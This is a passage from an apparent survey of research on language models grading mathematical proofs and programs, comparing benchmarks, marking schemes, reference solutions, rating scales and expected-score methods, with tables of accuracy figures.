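Olympiad problems need little background knowledge, and models have been trained on many of them. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested language models as judges on 888 model-written proofs for undergraduate and doctoral-exam problems. Experts with doctoral-level training read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from those that a small correction would fix. The judges had no reference solution.

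Kong and colleagues scored the judges in two ways. One score uses only the verdict, and the other also compares the judge's explanation and the location it gives for the error with the experts' notes. The table shows six of the eleven judges.

| Judge | Valid proofs passed | Invalid proofs failed | Invalid proofs failed for the right reason | Balanced F1, verdict only | Balanced F1, with reasons |
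|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 51.5% | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% | 55.0 | 47.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 54.4 | 51.0 |

When scoring included the models' reasons, the best score was 65.1. The models were weakest at rejecting invalid proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted nearly every valid proof but also about 62% of the invalid ones. About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections had a wrong or incomplete reason. Such rejections are good enough for a benchmark score but would mislead someone trying to fix the proof.

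GPT-OSS-120B rejected about 82% of the wrong olympiad solutions in Grayzel's study, but only 38.7% of the invalid proofs in Kong and colleagues' study. Harder mathematics, the lack of reference solutions and the choice of proofs probably all contribute to the gap. Kong and colleagues kept only proofs on which a judge's repeated verdicts disagreed, which removed the easy cases and made the scores lower than they would be on an ordinary mix of proofs. The models they tested are also a generation behind the best of late 2026.

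Two-thirds of the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted contained reasoning errors, such as false claims, circular arguments and unjustified leaps. Another 22% had structural faults, such as an unfinished argument. GPT-5.5 rarely made structural mistakes in its own proofs, so a model can miss errors in others' work that it usually avoids in its own. When it rejected valid proofs, it was nearly always because it was too strict about customary omissions or harmless choices of notation.

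Kong and colleagues compared how well each model wrote proofs with how well it judged them, using 31 of the doctoral-level problems. Models that wrote better proofs were better at rejecting invalid ones (rank correlation 0.78), but they also tended to accept fewer valid ones (−0.49). As a result, proof-writing skill was only weakly correlated with the overall judging score (0.21).

A model trained specifically to grade proofs did better than a stronger general model. Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs, rewarding it for correct reasons as well as correct verdicts. The model accepts a proof only if it finds the proof valid in each of eight separate readings. On 94 proofs held out from training, it scored 82.1 on verdicts alone, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5. However, the training set contained other proofs of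 the benchmark's problems, so the model may do less well on new problems.

*LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026) tests models on current research mathematics. Its software collects lemmas from new preprints and adds the definitions and assumptions needed to understand each one. A model then writes a proof and a judge grades it. In the first round, in September 2025, each model judged its own proofs, and mathematicians reviewed some of the proofs it accepted. Of the proofs they reviewed, the mathematicians upheld 83% of GPT-5's, 80% of DeepSeek-R1's and 67% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

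These figures measure precision, so they don't show how many sound proofs the judges rejected. They also rest on only 44 reviewed proofs, 10 to 20 per model, too few to rank the three judges. The models accepted only 7% to 12% of their own proofs, and most of the proofs they rejected were presumably wrong, so precision might have been higher on easier lemmas.

No experts have checked the later rounds, in which the choice of judge made a large difference. In the April 2026 round, GPT-5.5 wrote proofs of 120 lemmas. It accepted 49 of its own proofs when acting as judge, while DeepSeek-R1 accepted 62 and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 79. GPT-5.5's success rate therefore ranged from 41% to 66%, depending on the judge. Peyronnet and colleagues report the strictest judge's figure and expect newer judges to be at least as reliable as those of 2025. That expectation is plausible, but a strict judge can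 still be inaccurate.

### Checking a proof in parts

A judge that reads a long proof in one go has to keep track of every assumption and every earlier result. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, try to make this easier by dividing the proof into blocks. A language model first rewrites the proof as a series of lemmas and propositions, each with its premises, its conclusion and the argument connecting them, in ordinary mathematical language. The model must not repair the proof, and a further check compares the blocks with the original and sends back any that differ.

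The judge then reads the blocks one at a time and decides whether each block's argument establishes its conclusion, assuming that any other blocks it cites are correct. If every block passes and none depends on itself through a chain of citations, the whole proof is sound. In a separate final call, the model reviews the reported errors, discards trivial ones and gives a verdict at the user's chosen level of strictness.

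For example, one solution to a problem from the 2024 IMO proved that a set S can't contain both a number d and −d. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign, which doesn't follow, as the set {1, −2} shows. The two statements look alike and are far apart in the full solution. In the rewritten version, the judge had the earlier statement next to the lemma that misused it, and found the error.

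Barkallah and colleagues compared this block method with a judge that read the whole proof, using GPT-5.4 mini for both. On the 200 competition proofs in Hard2Verify, they ran each method eight times and counted a step as wrong if any run flagged it. Both methods found about 90% of the wrong steps, but the block method flagged 28% fewer correct ones. On 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected an error, the block method found more of the known errors and raised fewer false alarms. Both methods still missed roughly 40% of those errors after eight runs, and both reported several errors per paper that the authors hadn't mentioned, some of which may have been real.

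The researchers also used GPT-5.5 on 16 research-level proofs in which referees had found 24 errors. In a single run, the block method found 66% of these errors and the ordinary judge found 54%. About three-quarters of the errors each method reported were real.

Dividing the proof wasn't enough by itself to produce these gains. When the judge checked each original step separately with the whole solution in view, it raised fewer false alarms but missed many more errors. It needed about 56 calls per solution to find as many wrong steps as the ordinary judge found in one call. It did even worse when it saw each step in isolation. Without the final review of the reported errors, the block method did worse than the ordinary judge.

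That review matters because false alarms add up. If a judge wrongly flags 3% of sound blocks, a correct proof with ten blocks has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. If the judge reads the proof eight times and any flag counts, the chance rises to 91%, assuming the mistakes are independent. A judge tends to repeat its mistakes, so the actual rise would be smaller.

Peyronnet and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 graded more strictly when every step of a proof had to pass, accepting 25 of 120 proofs compared with 49 when it judged them whole. In an earlier round, GPT-5 rejected a correct proof over one unjustified remark, even though, by its own explanation, the main argument was correct and nothing later used the remark. Its instructions made no exception for harmless errors.

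*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tests a judge that checks proofs step by step, using 21 research-level proofs, 11 valid and 10 invalid. The judge must write out each step in more detail, separating what comes from the proof itself, what comes from outside sources and what is elementary. For every outside result, it must find a proof or a precise reference and confirm that the result applies. It rechecks any suspected error before rejecting a proof, and it accepts a proof only when it has verified every step.

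| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) | Total correct (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 reading the whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4 reading the whole proof | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Codex 5.4 reading sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Codex 5.4 writing out every step | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The figures are averages over three runs. Writing out every step caught all ten invalid proofs, including one that every other method accepted. But it also rejected three valid proofs, and overall it was no better than reading sentence by sentence. With so few proofs, a difference of one in either column means little.

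The judge rejected the three proofs because they relied on conventions that specialists leave unstated. In one, the experts assumed that a certain group was linear, meaning that its elements can be written as matrices, because researchers in that field usually mean such groups. The general definition doesn't guarantee this, so the judge rejected the proof. The other two proofs divided by numbers that could be zero under the stated definition, although they never are in the usual applications. Whether the judge was wrong to reject these proofs depends on how much a proof may leave to its readers.

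Sun also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly when the prompt asked for flaws or nontrivial gaps. The problems were public, so Sun suspects that Gemini had seen them or discussions of them during training. If that isn't the explanation, a well-worded prompt did better than the procedure.

### What a machine-checked proof adds

A machine check in a language such as Lean guarantees that every step of a proof is valid, which none of the judges described above can do. But the formal statement may not match the original problem. For the earlier task of finding every strictly increasing function with g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x, a careless translation might state only that g(x) = 5x satisfies the equation. Lean would accept a short proof of this, although the hard part is to show that no other function works. Small technical choices can also change the meaning. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals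 0 if both are declared as natural numbers. Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the original problem, and if a language model does so, it is again acting as a judge. Comparing statements is usually easier than checking a proof, because a statement is much shorter. But research problems often involve objects that Lean's library doesn't yet define, so the new definitions need checking too.

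For proofs in ordinary language, too, the theorem in the solution may not be the one the problem asked for. Barkallah and colleagues had the judge check this first on the 16 refereed proofs.

Machine checking also measures something slightly different from human marking. If a translator fills a gap while turning a written solution into Lean, the result shows that the theorem is true, but not that the original solution deserved full marks. If the translation fails, the cause may be an error in the proof, a gap in the library or the translator's lack of skill. When Barkallah and colleagues wrote their paper, formalizing a piece of modern research could still take experts months or years, even with AI assistance. Models are quickly reducing that effort, but a faster translation is no more certain to match the original problem.

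## Do rubrics and reference solutions make grades more accurate?

A rubric written for the specific problem makes a judge's grades more accurate, mainly because it stops the judge from giving too much credit to incomplete proofs. A reference solution on its own helps less. Both matter less when the judge only has to pass or fail a proof. Adding detail to a rubric that is already good often makes the grades worse.

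### One problem marked in four ways

One invented problem is to find every prime p for which p² + 2 is also prime. The only answer is p = 3, which gives 11. If p is any other prime, it isn't a multiple of 3, so p² leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3. Then p² + 2 is a multiple of 3 larger than 3, so it isn't prime.

Suppose a solver tries 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 and gets 6, 11, 27, 51 and 123. The solver notices that every value except 11 is a multiple of 3, states that the pattern continues, and concludes that p = 3 is the only answer. The answer and the observation are right, but there is no proof. The mark out of 7 depends on what the judge receives:

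| Help for the judge | What it contains | Likely mark |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions | "Mark from 0 to 7 for correctness and rigor" | Anything from 1 to 4 |
| Criteria list for all problems | 2 points for the final answer, 4 for valid reasoning, 1 for clarity | 3 |
| Reference solution | The proof above | 1 or 2 |
| Marking scheme | 1 point for finding p = 3 and checking 11, 4 for proving that p² leaves remainder 1 for every other prime, 2 for concluding that p² + 2 isn't prime, nothing for testing examples | 1 |

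The reference solution shows the judge which step is missing, but only the marking scheme says how many points that step is worth.

### ProofBench and ProofGrader

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues measured how much rubrics and reference solutions each improve grading accuracy. Their ProofBench dataset has 145 problems from six competitions between 2022 and 2025, including the IMO, the USAMO and the undergraduate Putnam contest. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote one proof per problem, and experts marked the 435 proofs from 0 to 7.

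Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes from the official solutions. For one USAMO problem about polynomials, the scheme gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and 2 points for each of three later steps. It also lists deductions and work that earns no points, such as giving only examples. Experts judged about 85% of the schemes reasonable and high-quality, and used them as a guide when marking. When two experts marked the same proof, their marks differed by at most one point 87.5% of the time.

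Six models then judged the proofs. The table shows the average distance between the judge's mark and the experts', in points out of 7.

| Judge | No help | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
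| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme reduced every judge's error more than the reference solution did. Five of the six judges had a smaller error with the scheme alone than with both, although the confidence intervals overlap. Adding the reference solution to the scheme made all six judges more generous. This helped o3, which was too strict with the scheme alone, but made the other five too generous.

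Ma and colleagues conclude that the choice of judge matters much more than the help it receives, but their results support this only for GPT-4o, the one judge of the six that isn't a reasoning model. GPT-4o did worse with a scheme than o3 did with no help. A scheme reduced the error of each of the other five by at least 0.61 points, and their errors with a scheme differed by at most 0.28 points.

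Most of the improvement is in the grades for weak proofs. On proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points, o3 gave 1.7 points too many on average when it had no grading scheme or reference solution. One Putnam proof relied on an inequality that fails for some of the numbers involved. Without help, o3 called the proof essentially correct and gave it 7 points, but it found the flaw and gave 1 point when it had both the scheme and the reference solution.

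Part of the gain, however, comes from giving the judge the same scheme that the experts used. With the experts' schemes, o3's error was 0.96 points. It rose to 1.16 with new schemes that Gemini wrote from the same instructions, and to 1.20 with schemes that o3 wrote. With only a reference solution, the error was 1.33, so the new schemes gave only a third to a half of the improvement that the experts' schemes did.

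The final system, ProofGrader, runs o3 five times with a marking scheme and a reference solution, and takes the median mark. Its average error is 0.926 points, compared with 0.981 for a single run, and 77.7% of its marks are within one point of the experts'. That is about ten percentage points below the agreement between two experts. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* also found that two experts agreed with each other more closely than any of 20 models agreed with the experts. The solutions in that study contained planted errors that matched particular deductions in the marking scheme, which should have made marking easier for a judge that had the scheme.

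Some of ProofGrader's mistakes come from how it applies the scheme. It gave too much credit to false arguments whose layout resembled the list of checkpoints. It also penalized some errors twice, first by withholding a checkpoint's points and then by applying a deduction. Its average error also depends on which proofs it grades. The error was only 0.43 on a set of proofs by two small models, and about 70% of those proofs deserved 0 points.

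To test how well ProofGrader picks the best proof from a set, Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and experts marked all 464. The proofs ProofGrader picked averaged 4.14 points, while always picking the best proof would have averaged 4.62. When o3 graded the proofs only as pass or fail, its picks averaged 2.48, partly because pass/fail grades don't rank the proofs that pass.

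This is a good result, but *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* reports that for 15 of the 29 problems, none of the 16 proofs earned 6 points or more. On those problems, ProofGrader could only find the best incomplete proof. It also had a reference solution to every problem, which unsolved problems don't have.

### Building a scheme from reference solutions

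In *REFGRADER*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) studied why judges are poor at giving partial credit. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade two sets of proofs in a single step, given only the problem and the solution. One set came from the 2025 IMO and USAMO, with most of the solutions that scored 0 removed, and the other had 90 solutions to IMO shortlist problems.

The judge almost never gave fewer than 3 points. Its average error on the contest proofs was 2.32 points, while giving every proof the average mark would have produced an error of only 1.87 points. The judge's marks still had a correlation of 0.66 with the experts' because it distinguished complete proofs from incomplete ones fairly well.

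Mahdavi and colleagues explain that a judge can give fair partial credit only if it knows how far the solver's approach is from a full proof. If the judge can't complete the proof by that approach, knowing a different proof isn't enough. Their system, RefGrader, therefore works in five steps:

1. It sorts human solutions from an online forum into groups that use similar approaches.
2. It finds the group closest to the solver's attempt.
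3. It breaks a solution from that group into main ideas and smaller steps.
4. It divides 7 points among them.
5. It looks for errors in the attempt, including contradictions with the reference solution, and marks the attempt by the new scheme.

Two variants change how the system assigns points. One gives more points for ideas that are harder to think of, and the other gives points for milestones, which are intermediate results that the solver may prove in any way. The table shows the average error in points and the weighted kappa.

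| Method | Contest proofs: error | Contest proofs: kappa | Shortlist proofs: error | Shortlist proofs: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 2.32 | 0.36 | 1.76 | 0.43 |
| Matching reference solution, no scheme | 2.27 | 0.42 | 1.58 | 0.55 |
| Basic scheme | 1.49 | 0.67 | 1.26 | 0.70 |
| More points for harder ideas | 1.33 | 0.72 | 1.19 | 0.72 |
| Points for milestones | 1.26 | 0.73 | 1.20 | 0.71 |
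| Both variants combined | 1.50 | 0.68 | 1.36 | 0.64 |

As in ProofBench, the scheme accounts for most of the improvement. RefGrader writes its own scheme, so here the judge can't have gained from sharing the experts' scheme. Extra computing doesn't explain the gain either, since averaging the single-step judge's marks over many runs brought no consistent improvement. The first, third and fourth steps don't depend on the solver's attempt, so the system can do them once per problem and reuse the results.

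A rubric adds less to pass or fail verdicts, because the single-step judge could already recognize complete proofs. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* found this with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on 204 contest proofs. The model passed nearly every correct proof, but only 23% of the proofs it passed were correct. A rubric raised this precision only to 24%. On problems with a final answer, the rubric raised precision from 60% to 92%, probably because it revealed the answer.

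### Two rubrics for the same university proofs

*QEDBENCH* tests whether judges respond to a change in rubric. Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues collected proofs by five models for 272 problems at late undergraduate and early graduate level. Experts marked the proofs from 0 to 1 using a rubric that lets a proof skip steps a specialist would find obvious. Seven judges marked the same proofs twice, once with this expert rubric and once with a course rubric, which penalizes using advanced theorems without deriving them.

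The judges' marks were too high in some subjects and too low in others. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's marks were 0.36 too high on average and Qwen 2.5 Max's were 0.30 too high. In their most lenient subjects, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave marks that were 0.20 and 0.18 too high. In complex analysis, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3 gave marks that were 0.15 and 0.14 too low, apparently because they required steps that the experts took for granted. Gemini 3 Pro's marks in algorithms were 0.05 too low. GPT-5.2 Pro's marks stayed closest to the experts' across the widest range of subjects.

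If a mark of 0.9 or more counts as a pass, the experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, DeepSeek-V3 72.2%, GPT-5.2 Pro 74.1% and Llama 4 Maverick 90.2%. DeepSeek-V3's pass rate is close to the experts' only because its errors partly cancel. It passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts failed and failed 12.3% of the proofs that the experts passed. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%.

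Changing the rubric had little effect. GPT-5.2 Pro's marks correlated with the experts' at 0.69 under the expert rubric and 0.67 under the course rubric, and its average error rose from 0.13 to 0.14. The stricter course rubric slightly lowered every solver's average mark, for example from 0.957 to 0.926 for Gemini 3 Pro's proofs. Gonzalez and colleagues call this "rubric insensitivity" and conclude that a judge's own standard of rigor largely overrides its instructions.

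The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it seems, because the experts marked only with the expert rubric. A judge that followed the course rubric perfectly should have agreed less with the experts' marks, and nobody knows how much less. The experiment also doesn't contradict the ProofBench results, since it compares two rubrics rather than grading with and without one.

### Rubrics for code

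*Rubric Is All You Need* (Pathak, Nakka and colleagues, 2025) compared general and problem-specific rubrics for grading code. It used 150 programs for algorithm problems from a practice website and 80 students' answers to a Java exam. Two human graders marked each program with the problem-specific rubric.

On the algorithm problems, marks from a panel of language models had a correlation of 0.56 with the human marks when the panel used a general rubric and 0.83 when it used a specific one. On the Java exam, the correlation was 0.90 with either rubric. The researchers explain that the exam's instructions already described what to write step by step and left students little choice of method, so a specific rubric would have added little.

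The 0.83 probably overstates the value of a specific rubric because, as in ProofBench, the human graders used the same rubric as the system. With the specific rubric, the system also had an extra step that identified the student's method before marking.

Such a rubric is useful for measuring what a student understands, but a high mark doesn't mean that the program works. On the exam, one student created a list in a way that Java doesn't allow. The human graders took off one mark for that step and gave the other eight. Unit tests would have given the program nothing, because it wouldn't compile.

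Pathak and colleagues also had a judge check one criterion of the Java rubric at a time, in separate prompts. Its marks were on average 11.5 points too low out of 35, while those of a judge given the whole rubric were about 3 points too high. When given only one criterion, the judge tended to give no points unless the code met it completely.

### When a simpler rubric is better

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organization RAND, give broader evidence against elaborate grading methods. They started with expert rubrics for four kinds of text: school essays, chatbots' replies to harmful requests, answers to biology questions, and records of AI agents trying to order DNA. The simplest method puts the whole rubric in one prompt. In the other methods, a model rewrites the rubric in more detail, a model splits it into weighted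 subcriteria, a model checks one item at a time, or software uses artificial examples to search for a better prompt. The table shows GPT-4.1's average error as a percentage of the scale.

| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology questions | Ordering DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric in one prompt | 13.4% | 9.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% |
| More detailed rubric | 13.1% | 43.6% | 12.9% | 13.3% |
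| Weighted subcriteria | 13.6% | 23.5% | not tested | not tested |
| One item at a time | not tested | not tested | 14.4% | 8.6% |
| Automatic prompt search | 20.2% | 46.9% | 12.2% | 18.8% |

The simplest method was best or nearly best every time, though smaller models sometimes did better when they graded one item at a time. On the biology questions, for instance, this reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%.

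The report's main finding is that a single rubric reduces error by 9 to 25 percentage points. That figure mostly reflects the advantage of a better model, because it compares the judges with weaker models that also used a single rubric. The comparison in the table is more relevant to the value of simplicity because the judge stays the same.

Dev and colleagues did not test mathematics, code or reasoning models, but Ma and colleagues found something similar with proofs. When the judge listed a proof's errors first and marked it in a second step, the grading error rose from 0.96 to 1.07 points for o3 but fell from 1.37 to 1.25 for the weaker o4-mini.

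RefGrader seems to be an exception, since its five-step method worked much better than a single step. This is probably because the extra steps give the judge a marking scheme it didn't have, whereas the RAND methods mostly rearrange or expand a rubric that experts had already written.

### Valid solutions by another route

A rubric based on one solution may penalize solvers who find another. In the invented problem, a solver could note that every prime above 3 has the form 6k + 1 or 6k − 1. Then p² + 2 equals 36k² ± 12k + 3, which is 3 times a whole number greater than 1, so it isn't prime. Checking p = 2 and p = 3 completes the proof. But the proof never shows separately that p² leaves remainder 1, so a judge that applies the scheme literally would withhold 4 of the 7 points.

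Experts who reviewed Gemini's marking schemes for Ma and colleagues found that the schemes usually gave partial credit for steps in the official solution. For one olympiad problem, the official markers had instead based partial credit on how strong a bound the solver proved. Under Gemini's scheme, a solver who proved a weaker but useful bound by another method could lose those points.

One remedy is to tell the judge to treat the scheme as a guide. With the grading prompt in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on the MathArena evaluation platform, the judge must put mathematical validity first. If a proof uses another valid method, the judge must match its steps to checkpoints with the same logical role and award those points. *QED-Nano* (2026) includes a prompt that also tells the judge that the reference solution is sufficient but other routes are acceptable. Under either prompt, the proof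 with 6k ± 1 should earn all 7 points.

Whether flexible or strict grading instructions work better depends on the judge. Ma and colleagues compared flexible instructions with strict ones that penalize any departure from the marking scheme. o3 had an error of 0.96 points with the flexible instructions and 1.10 with the strict ones, which made its marks too low. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini gave too much credit, and strict instructions reduced this, lowering their error by about 0.1 points. Flexibility therefore helps a judge that can tell a valid alternative solution from a plausible mistake, and today's strongest models are probably better at this than o3 was.

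Another remedy is to include several solution methods in the marking scheme. Pathak and colleagues' rubric for a program that checks whether two words are anagrams has separate marks for counting letters in one table, counting them in two tables, and sorting the letters of both words. For problems with several known solutions, Ma and colleagues told Gemini to write parallel lists of checkpoints and to count only the list that gives the highest mark. RefGrader chooses the reference solution closest to the attempt and gives credit for reaching a milestone result however the solver proved it.

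These remedies work best for complete proofs, because a judge can recognize that a proof is valid regardless of what the marking scheme contains. Gonzalez and colleagues told their experts to give such proofs full credit. An incomplete attempt that takes an unanticipated route is harder to mark, because the scheme has no checkpoints for measuring its progress. Luong and colleagues' judge failed in this way on the geometry proof described earlier, even though it had both a reference solution and a marking scheme.

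## How does the rating scale change the scores?

A judge without a marking scheme usually gives the whole answer one score, often from 1 to 10, and it may give nearly every answer the same score. When most answers get the top score, which is called *score saturation*, the scores no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

Singh and colleagues give an example from LiveCodeBench. For each number in one list, a program had to find the first number in another list that divides it. The small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote 16 programs and then graded each one separately from 1 to 10. Twelve programs got a 10, but only three of those were correct. The only other correct program got a 3. Picking one of the 12 top-scoring programs at random would therefore succeed a quarter of the time, the same as picking at random from all 16.

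The system broke the tie by taking the first program in the list, and that program was wrong. It tried every possible pair of numbers, which gives the right output on small inputs but takes too long on large ones. On another problem, all 16 programs got a 10 but only one was correct. The system picked the correct one only because it happened to be first in the list.

Scores that are more spread out aren't always better. On a problem about splitting a list into three parts, the two correct programs got a 3 and a 4, while an incorrect one got the highest score, a 6. One of the correct programs may have scored low because it is slow. It passed the tests, but as printed in the paper, it tries every pair of split points, about 45 billion for the longest lists allowed.

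Singh and colleagues call saturation a recurring problem, but they show selected examples and don't measure how often it happens. Their judge was also much weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

### Ties and labels

Ties do little harm if people only want to know which programs pass. They matter when a judge has to choose among several solutions, because a tie for the top score leaves the choice to chance.

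The labels on the scale may contribute to ties. The code prompt labels only 1, 5 and 10, so a judge that traces a program and finds no bug will naturally choose 10. The mathematics prompt's labels express confidence, so a judge that finds no error but is unsure has a reason to score lower. This should reduce ties if the judge's confidence estimates are accurate, but Singh and colleagues didn't test different labels on the same solutions.

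### Scores that drift to the middle

Training can push a judge's scores toward the middle of the scale instead of the top. This happened when Singh and colleagues rewarded a judge for how close its rating was to the test result, without a threshold. The reward was 1 − |v − y|, where v is the judge's rating between 0 and 1 and y is the test result, 0 or 1.

A rating of 0.5 always earns 0.5 under this rule. If the judge is 60% sure that a program is correct, a rating of 1 earns only slightly more on average, 0.6, and earns nothing when the judge is wrong. The researchers therefore call the middle rating a "safe bet". The threshold rewards only ratings within 0.2 of the truth, so the middle rating earns 0, while a rating of 1 still earns 0.6 on average. When the researchers trained a judge to grade programs one at a time, leaving out this threshold also damaged the model's ability to write programs.

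The threshold has a drawback: it encourages extreme ratings. A judge that is 60% sure earns 0.48 on average for a rating of 0.8 and 0.6 for a rating of 1. At any level of confidence, a judge does best by choosing an end of the scale. A judge that learned this perfectly would give only the highest and lowest ratings, and ties would be common.

A reward of 1 − (v − y)², where v is the judge's rating and y is the true label (0 or 1), would be highest, on average, when v equals the judge's real confidence. But the incentive is weak, because at 60% confidence the average reward is 0.76 for a rating of 0.6 and 0.75 for a rating of 0.5.

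### People and judges on three scales

The endpoints of a rating scale can affect the scores. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six language models rate the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. All raters could use fractions, so a rating of 7 out of 10 could also be given as 3.5 out of 5. If the endpoints had no effect, the scores would be the same after conversion to a common scale.

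The researchers measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation*. Unlike a rank correlation, the version that Li and colleagues use also checks whether two raters give the same scores. It splits the variation in scores into real differences between items, differences in how generous the raters are, and all remaining disagreement:

ICC = V_items / (V_items + V_raters + V_rest)

Suppose people give three items 2, 3 and 4 points, and a judge gives them 3, 4 and 5. The order is identical, so the rank correlation is 1. The intraclass correlation is lower because the judge scores every item one point higher. V_items is 1, V_raters is 0.5 and V_rest is 0, so the intraclass correlation is 1 / 1.5, or 0.67.

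The intraclass correlation also depends on how much scores differ between items. If people had given 0, 2 and 4 points and the judge 1, 3 and 5, V_items would be 4 and the intraclass correlation 0.89, although the judge would still score every item one point too high.

The table shows the results for all 150 items. The first two columns of figures give the reliability of each group's average score, and the third compares the two averages. The last column gives the average distance between them as a share of the scale.

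| Scale | Reliability of the people's average | Reliability of the judges' average | Agreement between people and judges | Distance between people and judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that people and model judges agree best on the 0–5 scale, but its lead over the 0–100 scale is only 0.013, which could easily be chance with 150 items. The drop in agreement on the 0–10 scale is larger. The scale's length can't explain this drop, since agreement was higher on the much longer 0–100 scale.

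The human raters may explain part of the change. Agreement among the six men fell from 0.904 on the 0–5 scale to 0.836 on the 0–10 scale, while agreement among the six women barely changed. Agreement between the men's average and the judges' fell from 0.839 to 0.751, while for the women it fell from 0.831 to 0.805. With only six people in each group, one or two unusual raters could have caused much of the difference.

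The scale that gave the highest agreement with people varied by task. It was 0–5 on four of the six tasks, 0–100 for judging how similar two sentences are, and 0–10 for the chat replies of MT-Bench. The choice of judge affected agreement more than the scale did. On the 0–5 scale, agreement with people was 0.816 for GPT-4o and 0.596 for Mistral 7B, a small model.

These results provide little evidence about grading code or competition mathematics, because none of the six tasks tested either. MT-Bench comes closest, since some of its questions involve mathematics or coding, but it supplied only 25 of the 150 items. The other tasks involved rating summaries, toxic language, moral choices and answers to factual questions. The judges also ran without extended reasoning, which most judges of proofs and programs now use.

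The study is more useful as a warning that the intraclass correlation can be low because the items are alike, even when the judge's scores are close to people's. On the 0–5 scale, people and judges differed by about 10% of the scale on both summaries and sentence similarity. Yet the intraclass correlation was 0.58 for summaries and 0.91 for sentence similarity, probably because the summaries differed less in quality.

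Li and colleagues also checked whether each judge's scores stayed consistent when the scale changed, using all 5,497 items in the six benchmarks. Averaged over the judges, agreement across the three scales was 0.96 for moral choices but only 0.74 for MT-Bench. Some of the inconsistency would have appeared even on a single scale, because the scoring involved some randomness.

### The expected score

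A single printed score hides how sure the judge was. Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. At the point where the judge writes its score, software can read these probabilities and calculate the *expected score*, which weights each possible score s by its probability P(s):

expected score = Σ s × P(s)

Suppose a judge grades two programs from 1 to 10. For the first, it assigns probabilities of 55%, 35% and 10% to the scores 10, 9 and 8, so the expected score is 5.5 + 3.15 + 0.8 = 9.45. For the second, it assigns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to the scores 10, 6 and 2, so the expected score is 5 + 1.8 + 0.4 = 7.2. If software keeps only the most likely score, both programs get a 10. The second program's expected score is lower because the judge gives low scores more probability.

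Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the expected score with the most likely score on pairs of answers with known human preferences. The expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons across four judges and several kinds of prompt. When GPT-4o scored each answer separately from 1 to 9, without written reasoning, using the expected score raised its accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark from 84.0% to 88.0%.

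In that test, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and its expected scores picked the better answer in 72% of those ties. A tie counted as half a success, so breaking ties at random would have gained nothing on average. The probabilities must therefore have contained information about which answer was better.

Wang and colleagues also tried a scale of 1 to 99. Ties between GPT-4o's most likely scores rose from 17% to 20%. When the researchers instead used the expected score, rounded to the nearest whole number, the longer scale cut ties from 16% to 3% and raised accuracy from 85.2% to 86.5%. The unrounded expected score was slightly less accurate on the longer scale, at 86.7%. The longer scale therefore helped only when the method of reading the score used the extra points.

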